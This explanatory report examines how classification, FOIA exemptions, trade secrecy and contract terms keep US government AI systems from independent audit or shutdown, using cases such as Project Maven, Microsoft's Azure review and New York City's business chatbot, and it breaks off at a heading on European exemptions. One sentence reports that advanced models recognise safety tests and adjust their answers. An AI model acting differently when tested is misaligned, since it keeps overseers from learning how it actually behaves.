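# How secrecy, legal immunity and contracts can keep government AI systems from being audited or shut down

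## What audit and shutdown mean for a government AI system, and what can block them

Government AI systems are computer programs that learned at least part of their behaviour from data and that public bodies use to answer questions, score people, sort cases or recommend actions. Some are small, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an example in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026). It is a statistical formula that scores families in one Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Others are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, summarise and rank. Armies and intelligence agencies use these models too.

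When a government AI system goes wrong, people need to be able to notice the problem and stop the system. Rules on classified information, immunity from lawsuits and the terms of supply contracts can obstruct both. These mostly predate AI and serve other purposes, such as keeping military plans from an enemy, but together they can mean that very few people may inspect a system and even fewer can switch it off.

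### Audit and shutdown

An audit is an examination of how a system works and what it does, by someone who neither built it nor runs it. A test by the agency's own project team doesn't count, but an examination by the agency's inspector general does, because an inspector general is a watchdog inside the agency who investigates it and reports to Congress. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on AI systems with several interlocking components, nearly 75% of the audits covered were internal. This is probably because insiders already have the data and the technical access.

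Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish between verification and evaluation within an audit. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as an agency's statement that an officer reviews every decision. Evaluation measures the system's properties, such as how often it is wrong. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to hand over. At the highest, the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything important. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible, even with a company that cooperates.

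Brundage and colleagues' proposal concerns the companies that develop the most advanced models, but a government system also includes the agency's instructions to the model, the records it reads, the score at which an officer acts, and the officer. They accept that someone must assess these separately in each high-risk setting. They also note that developers may supply some customers with versions that have fewer safeguards, which limits what anyone can learn by testing the public product. For example, the version of a model that an army uses may differ from the commercial version an outsider can buy.

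How much an auditor needs to see depends on what she wants to find out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access to the model, data and computing power as resources that audits need in varying amounts, and starts from the observation that AI firms are reluctant to give access to the model. An auditor can answer some questions without inside access by submitting test cases and reading the answers, but she needs the developer's files for others, such as whether the training data came from an unlawful search.

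Shutdown means an enforceable decision that a system, or one use of it, must stop. A critical report, a warning label or a promise to improve does not count. Enforcement can rest on law, as with a court order, or on technical control, as when a company closes the account a customer uses to reach its model. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to "safely discontinue" an AI function if a "high-impact" use fails to meet minimum safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum, M-25-21, does not impose this duty on intelligence agencies, and other agencies apply it to themselves. They can also waive some of the safeguards, though Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that they must disclose the waivers.

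Seven parties might try to audit a system or shut it down. The agency that runs it and the company that supplied it see it most closely, but by definition neither can audit it. If the contract and the technology allow, the agency can stop it by internal order and the supplier by withdrawing the service. A court can order a shutdown, but judges generally see only what the litigants present. A legislature can summon officials, withhold money or ban a practice by statute. Inspectors general and public audit offices, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, specialize in examining agencies and normally finish with recommendations. A regulator, such as a data protection authority, may be able to both audit a system and shut it down, if its statute covers the agency. A person whom the system has scored or flagged can do neither, but can complain, ask for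 records or sue.

None of the seven sees everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the same point about AI audits generally, noting that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users observe behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test. A good audit would combine the two kinds of knowledge, but much of the law in this area keeps them separate.

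### Secrecy, immunity and contract

Secrecy withholds information, and it may be official, as with classified files, or commercial. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of commercial secrecy. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess the model, but trade secret protection denies them access. That barrier is a policy choice that ordinary legislation could remove.

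Legal immunity can deny a person a remedy even when she can prove what happened to her, because the law shields the defendant. The best-known form is sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented. Officials and government contractors have their own protections. An AI system has no immunity itself, because it is not a legal person, owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. Calling it "immune" is shorthand for saying that an agency, an official or a company is immune. This matters because one defendant's immunity need not cover another, and a rule that bars compensation may still let a judge order the agency to stop.

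A contract decides who may change the model, who may look at the logs, what the customer may do with the system and whether the supplier can cut it off. Such control was at issue in the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. One federal judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In a separate case, an appeals court held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter the model's design, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

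These barriers work separately, so a system can be nearly impossible to audit and still easy to stop. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company's privacy commitments barred investigators from opening the customer's files. They instead read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's account, including details of the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. By 25 September Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions involved, citing its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance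 of civilians.

Microsoft thus stopped a service whose content it had never seen. It needed outside help to do so, as Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not reach. The work itself may have continued without Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, cited the Guardian's sources in reporting that the unit had moved the data in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

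New York City's business chatbot, by contrast, was easy to examine but slow to shut down. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to explain local rules to business owners, and anyone with a web browser could ask it questions. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, did so in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also told users that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The reporters did not need access to the model, its training data or its contract.

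Days after the first story, the city chose to leave the tool on its official website, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses* (2024). Officials added disclaimers, corrected some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. It stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February it was gone. The reporting contributed to this decision, because a member of his transition team had read it and brought it to him. Taking the bot down was never technically hard, but the reporters could not order it, and the previous administration, which could, had defended the bot.

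### The double black box

The chatbot's critics could at least see its answers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has written about systems whose answers outsiders can't see. She compares them to one box inside another, a metaphor she discussed with Rozenshtein and Patja in *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast episode about her book of the same name. The outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work. Anyone who gets past it still has to make sense of the inner box, an AI model whose workings are hard to interpret, even for experts.

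Deeks's argument is mostly about how this affects the government lawyers, judges, members of Congress and inspectors general who normally oversee secret work on the public's behalf. *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt published by the Miller Center, starts with the lawyers, who need to know where the data came from to advise on whether an operation is legal. It will be hard to trace what data the government's own scientists used for training, and harder still for a contractor's. If an agency collected some of it without a legally required warrant, nobody may notice. Deeks recalls a case not involving AI in which the office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervises them.

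Congress has long struggled to follow technically complex secret programmes, even when its committees have access to them. Officials may not understand the technology any better. The staff of a national commission on AI met many who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Blame is also hard to assign, a problem Deeks calls "double unaccountability". When a drone strike kills civilians, classification can already hide whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If an AI model was involved, responsibility spreads further, to whoever built, trained, bought or relied on it. Some of these will be private contractors, which are not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government records.

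The argument is persuasive about secrecy but somewhat less so about the inner box. Some government models are readable. Auditors can inspect the Allegheny formula, for example, and see which facts about a family raise its score. Even when nobody can read a model, auditors can count its mistakes, as the New York reporters did. With a list of everyone the system flagged and a record of what happened to them, an auditor could calculate an error rate without understanding the computation. She could not explain the errors, though, and a lawyer or a judge may well need that explanation. Testing from outside has also become less reliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that the most advanced models recognise safety tests with an accuracy near 80% and adjust their answers. Still, to find out whether a system is getting people wrong, auditors probably need the records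 in the outer box more than the mathematics in the inner one.

Government secrecy, the outer box, can also be partly lifted. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) points out that Congress has required the government to review major surveillance-court opinions for declassification, and that the public learned from them how certain programmes operated and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. She is less sure about Deeks's main remedy, a law that would make agencies report their use of high-risk AI to Congress. Such reporting duties suit discrete events, such as a covert operation, but an AI system may run continuously, so somebody would have to decide which of its outputs count as an event.

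### Who may look inside

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. To see specific information, she must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". *Need-to-know*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, defines this as a determination within the executive branch that she requires the information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. The rule limits how much any one careless or disloyal person can give away. Under the 1995 executive order *Access to Classified Information*, published in the Federal Register, an authorised holder of the information makes that determination, so an expert with the right clearance and good reason to be worried may need the people she wants to examine to grant her access. Special access programs restrict access to even fewer people.

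Suppose a border agency licenses a language model from a private company and runs it on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance. Each day the model reads travel records and intelligence reports and ranks arriving travellers for detention, and officers detain those at the top of the list. The model repeatedly flags the wrong people.

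The evidence of this is divided among the people involved. A traveller held overnight in a cell knows that the officers have the wrong person, but not that a model chose her. The officers know that they keep letting people go, but may attribute this to caution. The company's engineers may know that their model confuses similar names, but they can't see what it does on a network they have no access to. The agency could combine this evidence if someone there decided to count the errors.

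If nobody there does, who else could find out? And who, having found out, could make it stop?

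## How classification and commercial confidentiality hide a system

Suppose a reporter hears that the border agency is using a language model to rank travellers. She can ask the press office, look for the contract in the government's spending database, or request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Officials can lawfully withhold the information in all three cases, though not always for the same reason.

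### The decision to classify

President Obama set the rules on classified information in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the classification system. An executive order is an instruction to the government's own staff, so any later president could rewrite it without Congress, but none appears to have done so. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the 2009 order as the current governing order in *Exemption 1*, its guide for people who request records.

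An official may classify new information only if four conditions hold. She must have "original classification authority", which starts with the president and which senior officials can delegate in writing. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced for it. It must concern one of eight subjects, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. Finally, she must judge that disclosing the information could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and she must be able to identify or describe the damage.

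The last condition is weaker than it looks because the official may never have to write down what the damage would be unless someone sues. She has to mark the document with a reason for classifying it, but citing one of the eight subjects is enough.

Much classified material never goes through this test. The border agency's model reads intelligence reports already marked Secret. Staff who extract or summarise those reports must carry the marking forward, and they need no classification authority to do so. A ranking that draws on the reports, or a log of mistakes that repeats their contents, would probably inherit the marking. Nobody would have to decide that the log itself could cause harm. An official could also classify a log of harmless entries on the ground that together they revealed something damaging, such as which routes the agency watches.

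The official who classifies information is supposed to set a date or event for declassifying it, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. This is little help with AI, because an agency will probably have replaced the model several times before the first records come out.

The government can set up a special access program for its most sensitive work. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. A statute must require the program, or the official must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. The number of people with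 access must be "reasonably small". An agency head can limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most vulnerable programs. One or two officials with no technical staff could check a program's paperwork, but they could hardly audit an AI model. Congress receives reports on these programs under separate rules.

### Missing contracts

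Public spending records can still contain information about a classified system. Agencies normally report their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System, which supplies data to the public website USASpending.gov. Researchers used these records to follow Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and applies AI to images from drones and satellites.

Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes the deletion of public records for two contracts with ECS Federal, a technology staffing company, worth about $200 million in total. One, worth $142 million, was for drone and satellite surveillance under Maven. The other, worth $52.25 million, involved gathering open-source and commercially available data on an Army network.

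Ten days after Poulson asked for comment, a defence official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The first lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can keep out of the database, including those whose details are classified or would compromise national security. The second exempts agencies that the regulation doesn't cover, such as the CIA. The Pentagon would not tell Poulson which exempt agency was involved, or whether it was relying on the national security clauses.

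The deletion seems to have protected little, because Poulson had written about the contracts three years earlier and his organisation, Tech Inquiry, had kept copies. A foreign intelligence service could have kept copies too. The deletion is most likely to hinder auditors, reporters and litigants who start looking later, because they need a supplier's name and a contract number to write a precise records request.

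Other purchases are hard to find even when no records have been deleted. Poulson points out that agreements made under "other transaction authority", which bypasses the ordinary procurement rules, appear only on the older database site and not on USASpending.gov. The Army used this authority for a deal worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles.

### Refusing a records request

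Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency has 20 working days to respond to a request, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. The agency may withhold information covered by any of nine exemptions, but it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Four of the exemptions matter most for AI systems.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers records only if they are "in fact properly classified", so a judge can check the classification. Exemption 3 covers anything that another statute keeps secret. The CIA relies on the CIA Act of 1949, and FOIA Advisor, a site that follows records law, reports a ruling that accepted this. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques, and guidelines whose release could help people get round the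 law.

A border agency enforces the law, so it could try Exemption 7(E) even for a model that involved nothing classified. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, did this when Tax Analysts, a publisher, requested records on the "data cards" for the agency's AI models. A data card is usually a short standard description of a model or its data. The IRS argued that 7(E) covered much of what was in the cards. In October 2026 a judge granted the IRS's motion in part and denied it in part, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

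Exemption 3 can cover records that classification does not. In March 2018 the reporter Sam Biddle asked the Pentagon for records of the Maven team's use of Google technology. Nearly a year later the department told him that it had found 5,000 pages and that all of them were exempt, he wrote in The Intercept (2019). It said that some pages contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information. For all 5,000 it relied on a statute about "critical infrastructure security information", which the statute defines as "sensitive but unclassified". The Pentagon therefore did not have to show that any page met the test for classification.

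Biddle sued, and in September 2024 Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the claim in a *Memorandum Order*. The Pentagon had argued that the records would help an adversary identify "capabilities and vulnerabilities" in its approach to AI. Kelly answered that an approach is not usually infrastructure and that the statute concerns vulnerabilities, not capabilities. He also doubted the department's claim, supported by two sentences, that it could release no part of any document. The statute also requires weighing the public interest, as the Reporters Committee's page on *Milner v. Department of Defense* explains.

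Even so, six and a half years after the request, the ruling did not require the Pentagon to release any pages. Kelly allowed it to try again to justify withholding them, told it to raise all its exemptions together this time, and noted that it could show him evidence in private.

This pattern is common. In September 2025 another judge found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had used "identical boilerplate language" for each of its Exemption 1 claims, and refused to uphold some of them, according to a Department of Justice summary (2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department won on a renewed motion by naming specific harms, such as the exposure of intelligence targets, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). A requester who defeats an agency's first motion may therefore get a better explanation but no documents.

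### Neither confirm nor deny

Biddle at least knew that 5,000 pages existed. An agency can refuse to say whether it has any records if their existence is itself classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might answer this way, but it required the CIA to justify its position publicly, in as much detail as possible, before the judge considered secret evidence.

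Such a reply can conceal whether there is an AI system to audit, but it does not always succeed. Raw Story, a news site that sued the Navy for records, reports that Judge Loren AliKhan rejected a claim that acknowledging the records would help adversaries "better avoid detection". She found the claim so vague that it could apply to any case handled by the Navy's criminal investigators.

The NSA could hardly give this reply about its use of AI in general, because its leaders have discussed that use in public. Rather and Toomey, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list uses that include processing human language, searching networks for threats and monitoring the agency's own analysts. Officials have withheld the assessments of these tools. In October 2022 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA issued a joint evaluation of how the NSA was building AI into its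 interception work. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the evaluation identified basic gaps in how the agency keeps track of its AI capabilities. The public could not read this internal audit, even in redacted form.

The ACLU asked for the report in March 2024. It also requested an AI roadmap that Congress had ordered, a 60-day study of generative AI, and any assessments of the effects on privacy and civil rights. None of the three agencies it approached had released anything by the deadline, and it sued that April. The ACLU's case page (2024) lists the suit as ongoing. *Parties* (2025), published by Mealey's in June 2025, describes two lawsuits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA, apparently including this one. The parties had told the courts that they were negotiating over the requests or that the agencies had begun to hand over records. No court appears to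 have ruled since then on whether the NSA may withhold the evaluation.

### The ban on hiding misconduct

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment. The 1982 executive order on classification had almost the same wording. On its face, the rule would stop the border agency from classifying its error log to avoid looking incompetent.

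The difficulty is that the words "in order to" concern the official's motive. An official who can point to some real risk can cite a lawful motive, whatever else the secrecy hides. A record that reveals misconduct can therefore still be properly classified. In *ACLU v. Department of Defense* (2011), a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold details of interrogation techniques that the president had since banned.

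People who might object to a system's classification are also badly placed to challenge it. The order encourages "authorized holders" of information, who are people the government has already given access, to challenge its classification. It tells agencies to protect them from retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. The departments of State, Defense and Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sit on that panel alongside the National Archives, so the agencies that classify information are well represented. Outsiders can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the same panel, but they first have to know what to request.

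A requester can also challenge the classification in court, because FOIA's Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. Judges sometimes read the documents privately, but they tend to defer to an agency's prediction of harm if it is specific and plausible. The agency can classify information after the FOIA request arrives, as long as it reviews each document individually and a senior official takes part. To prove that the purpose was concealment, the requester would usually need evidence from the withheld documents.

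### Trade secrets

A company that licenses a model to a government agency will want to keep the model's parameters, its training data and perhaps its test results secret. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets the agency withhold such material from the public.

In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold commercial information from the public. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps, and the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, fought the release. Courts had long asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has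 promised to keep it private.

An AI company can easily meet both conditions by keeping its test results private and asking the agency for a confidentiality clause in the contract. But a 2016 amendment to FOIA allows agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm from release, and some trial judges have used it to revive part of the old test. Exemption 4 is also limited to information the government obtained from outside. If the border agency's own staff counted the model's mistakes, the count would not be the supplier's confidential information, unless it revealed something the supplier had provided.

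A company can waive its own trade secrecy claim, so an agency with enough bargaining power could insist on a waiver before it signs a contract. Without a waiver, officials have little freedom to publish, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Only the government can lift classification, however, so a supplier cannot publish a classified report even if its own engineers wrote it.

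Commercial confidentiality and classification differ most in court. A judge can make a company hand over trade secrets under a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts study the material but not share it. Litigants have used such orders to examine secret scoring formulas, including the one Houston's schools used to rate teachers. A judge in a civil case generally cannot do this with classified records, because the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and who has a need to know.

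Classification and commercial confidentiality often cover the same system. The company would own the border agency's model, while the government would own the travel records, intelligence reports and rankings. A traveller who overcame one's objections to disclosure would still face the other's. Even if the company published everything it knew, she would not learn how often the model was wrong at the border.

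### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep some of this hidden. If the border model gave extra weight to one-way tickets bought with cash less than two days before departure, a smuggler who knew this would buy a return ticket by card a week ahead. If he also knew the exact score at which officers detain people, he could work out how many suspicious habits he could keep without being detained. Honest travellers would have no reason to change their behaviour, so publishing the rule could lead the agency to detain more innocent people and fewer smugglers.

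A copy of the model would be even more useful to the smuggler, who could test invented travellers on it until one passed, without alerting the agency. If he knew which sources the agency trained it on, he might plant misleading records in them. Facts that are harmless alone can also be damaging in combination, which is a serious objection to releasing even small pieces of information.

These arguments are convincing for thresholds, input weights and the model itself, but much less so for error rates. If the agency announced that officers had released 950 of every 1,000 travellers the model flagged, smugglers would learn that the model was poor, but not how to get past it. The agency might reply that publishing the figure would weaken deterrence, but withholding it for that reason comes close to classifying a record to conceal inefficiency. Information about missed cases needs more care, because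 if the agency disclosed that the model caught almost nobody who arrived by ferry, smugglers would take the ferry. The agency could publish the overall rate of false alarms and keep the breakdown of misses secret.

The legal basis is usually safer to release. A target gains little from knowing which statute authorises the ranking, or whether the agency's lawyers think detention requires individual suspicion. A legal opinion may describe the technique, but officials can black out those passages, as they have with the surveillance court's opinions.

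It is harder to decide whether an agency is justified in hiding that a system exists at all. The case for refusing to acknowledge a system is weaker when the acknowledgement would be more general. If the NSA revealed that it could recognise voices on one particular phone network, its targets would probably switch to another. But if the border agency acknowledged that it used software to help select travellers, smugglers would learn little that they did not already assume.

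Executive Order 13526 already requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put the classified material in a separate annex if it makes up only a small part of the document. An audit report could state the system's purpose, legal basis and false alarm rate in its main text and leave the thresholds to the annex. The arguments about smugglers do not justify withholding the annex from an auditor with a clearance.

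### Overclassification

Officials often classify too much. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 to address the problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records. The Pentagon still had the problem in August 2026, when the Air Force published a notice asking companies for ideas on new classification tools. Lawrence and Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, report that the Air Force admitted hundreds of officials were making original classification decisions with outdated software, resulting in high error rates and frequent overclassification. The Pentagon also had a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. The notice does not establish how much of the material should be public, but the Pentagon had no obvious reason to exaggerate its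 own mistakes.

The department proposes to address the problem with more AI. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. The first deployment is due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for contractors. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. On 24 November Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

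ACME could make the Pentagon more open. Feinberg complains in his memo that current procedures delay the release of important information and erode public trust, and software could work through old files faster than people can. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence and Vincent that automation might help with material that people over-protect, under-protect or mislabel. He also warned that AI could misclassify material faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from a larger number of declassified fragments.

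If the tools learn from past decisions that were often too cautious, they may repeat that caution across far more documents. The executive order gives original classification authority to officials, who must be able to describe the damage they expect, so a person should still be accountable for each new decision. That person might simply approve the tool's suggestion without examining it, so an auditor could start with a record of how often officials overruled the tool. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when DefenseScoop, which broke the story, asked which AI models the trial would use.

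## National-security exemptions in AI rules

The duty to examine a government AI system usually comes from rules written for AI, and the main ones in the United States and Europe make exceptions for national security. The public may know an exempt system's name, supplier and purpose, yet no AI rule requires anyone to list it, test it or stop using it. A reporter could therefore defeat every claim of secrecy and still not get an audit, because a court can release one only if somebody carried it out.

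### What counts as a national security system

Congress wrote the American definition for laws on information security, years before language models existed. It is in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, and it covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, including those a contractor runs on its behalf. Under the definition, which NIST reproduces, such a system is a national security system if its function, operation or use:

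- involves intelligence activities;
- involves making or breaking codes for national security purposes;
- involves commanding and controlling armed forces;
- involves equipment built into a weapon as an essential part; or
- is directly critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies if the agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information, but none of the five items in the list depends on classification. For example, software that aims a ship's gun is a national security system even if the manufacturer publishes its manual.

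The definition excludes routine business applications such as payroll and logistics only from the item on critical missions. An agency therefore can't exempt its payroll system by arguing that paying soldiers is critical to a military mission. The item covering any system whose use "involves" intelligence activities has no such exclusion, and the statute does not say how much intelligence activity is enough.

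Agencies decide which of their own systems meet the definition of a national security system, and they don't seem to do it consistently. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets cybersecurity policy for these systems, ordered a working group to "deconflict" the identification of national security systems and other systems in civilian agencies.

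### The budget office's rules

OMB's March 2024 rules for federal AI, M-24-10, required agencies to inventory their AI uses, assess the impact of those that affected people's rights or safety, and stop any that did not meet minimum safeguards. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and kept much of that structure for "high-impact" uses. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that M-25-21 explicitly exempts AI in national security systems, as M-24-10 did. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exemption, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

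The exemption removes every duty in M-25-21. The memorandum doesn't require an agency to write an impact assessment for an exempt system, disclose a waiver or shut the system down. The agency doesn't have to list the system in its public inventory either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to lean toward reporting a use when they are unsure, but it excludes AI in national security systems and anything within the intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA. Readers of the public inventories therefore can't tell whether an exempt system exists.

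The exemption applies to AI "when it is being used" in a national security system, so the same language model could be exempt on one network and subject to the full rules on another.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10, records fears that an agency could exempt a system with a trivial national security purpose, which would shield AI used in law enforcement and immigration. Some commenters asked what would happen to "dual-use" systems, which serve both civilian and security purposes.

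OMB answered that it had to exempt national security systems because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI barred OMB's guidance from applying to them and left them to a separate memorandum. OMB added that the law limits the grounds for designating a system as a national security system, and that designated systems face strict cybersecurity controls. Those controls protect against intruders but do little to prevent a model from confusing two travellers with similar names.

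President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but OMB's memo M-25-21 kept the exemption. Part of the exemption has a basis in statute. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws behind OMB's rules, does not cover the intelligence community, and its inventory requirement does not apply to the Pentagon. Neither limit applies to a border agency. According to OMB, the exemption for a civilian agency's national security systems came from the 2023 order.

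Even when the exemption doesn't apply, the rules set no fixed penalty for an agency that ignores its duty to stop a failing system. Some commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that.

### What governs the exempted systems

In October 2024 Biden issued the promised memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) closed the gap on paper by placing every federal use of AI under either OMB's rules or the framework.

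The framework prohibited some uses, such as letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. It classed others as high-impact, including labelling someone a terrorist or other national security threat where the label could affect their liberty or ability to enter the country. Agencies had to catalogue high-impact uses, test them and assess their risks. The border agency's ranking would probably have counted as high-impact.

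These rules lasted less than two years. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was issued under NSM-25, so it appears to have been rescinded too. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

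NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards, 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy must contain reporting requirements and should match M-25-21 as closely as is "appropriate". A classified annex was due in the same period. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and no such policy appears to be public. Officials may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

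Until a policy appears, the public rules are mostly general principles. NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable and controllable. It forbids using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It has no published list of prohibited or high-impact uses. Outsiders cannot enforce it in court because it states that it creates no legal rights.

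Commentators disagree about the direction of policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to respect the rights it mentions. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution by an administration that had left AI companies fairly free. Both could be right, since a government can become more careful about the security of AI models and less careful about the people its own models affect. EPIC's point matters more to anyone who wants to audit an exempt system.

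A week after NSPM-11, NSPM-12 ordered each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The inventory is an internal document for the director of the NSA and need only give the number of systems. NSPM-12 also lets the director order "any lawful action" on a system's operation in response to a serious threat to information security. The director could presumably switch off the border agency's model if a foreign hacker had broken into it, but not because it had led to the wrong travellers being jailed, since that is not a threat to information security.

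Individual departments can fill some of the gap with their own policies. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the US border agency, revised its AI directive, which covers national security systems and the department's intelligence units. The directive prohibits officials from relying solely on AI output to make arrests, conduct searches or detain people's property. It also lets the chief AI officer and certain other officials order an end to any use that breaks the rules. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the new version lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if she documents her reasons and stays within the law and government-wide policy.

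FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Waivers must respect government-wide policy, but this requirement constrains them less when a system is exempt, because the most detailed such policy, M-25-21, doesn't apply to it.

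Other departments rely on policies written elsewhere. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) excluded national security systems from its AI policy and said in a footnote that other policies govern them. Its examples were the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and weapons directive and the intelligence community's ethics principles, none of which was written for a transport department.

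### The European exemptions

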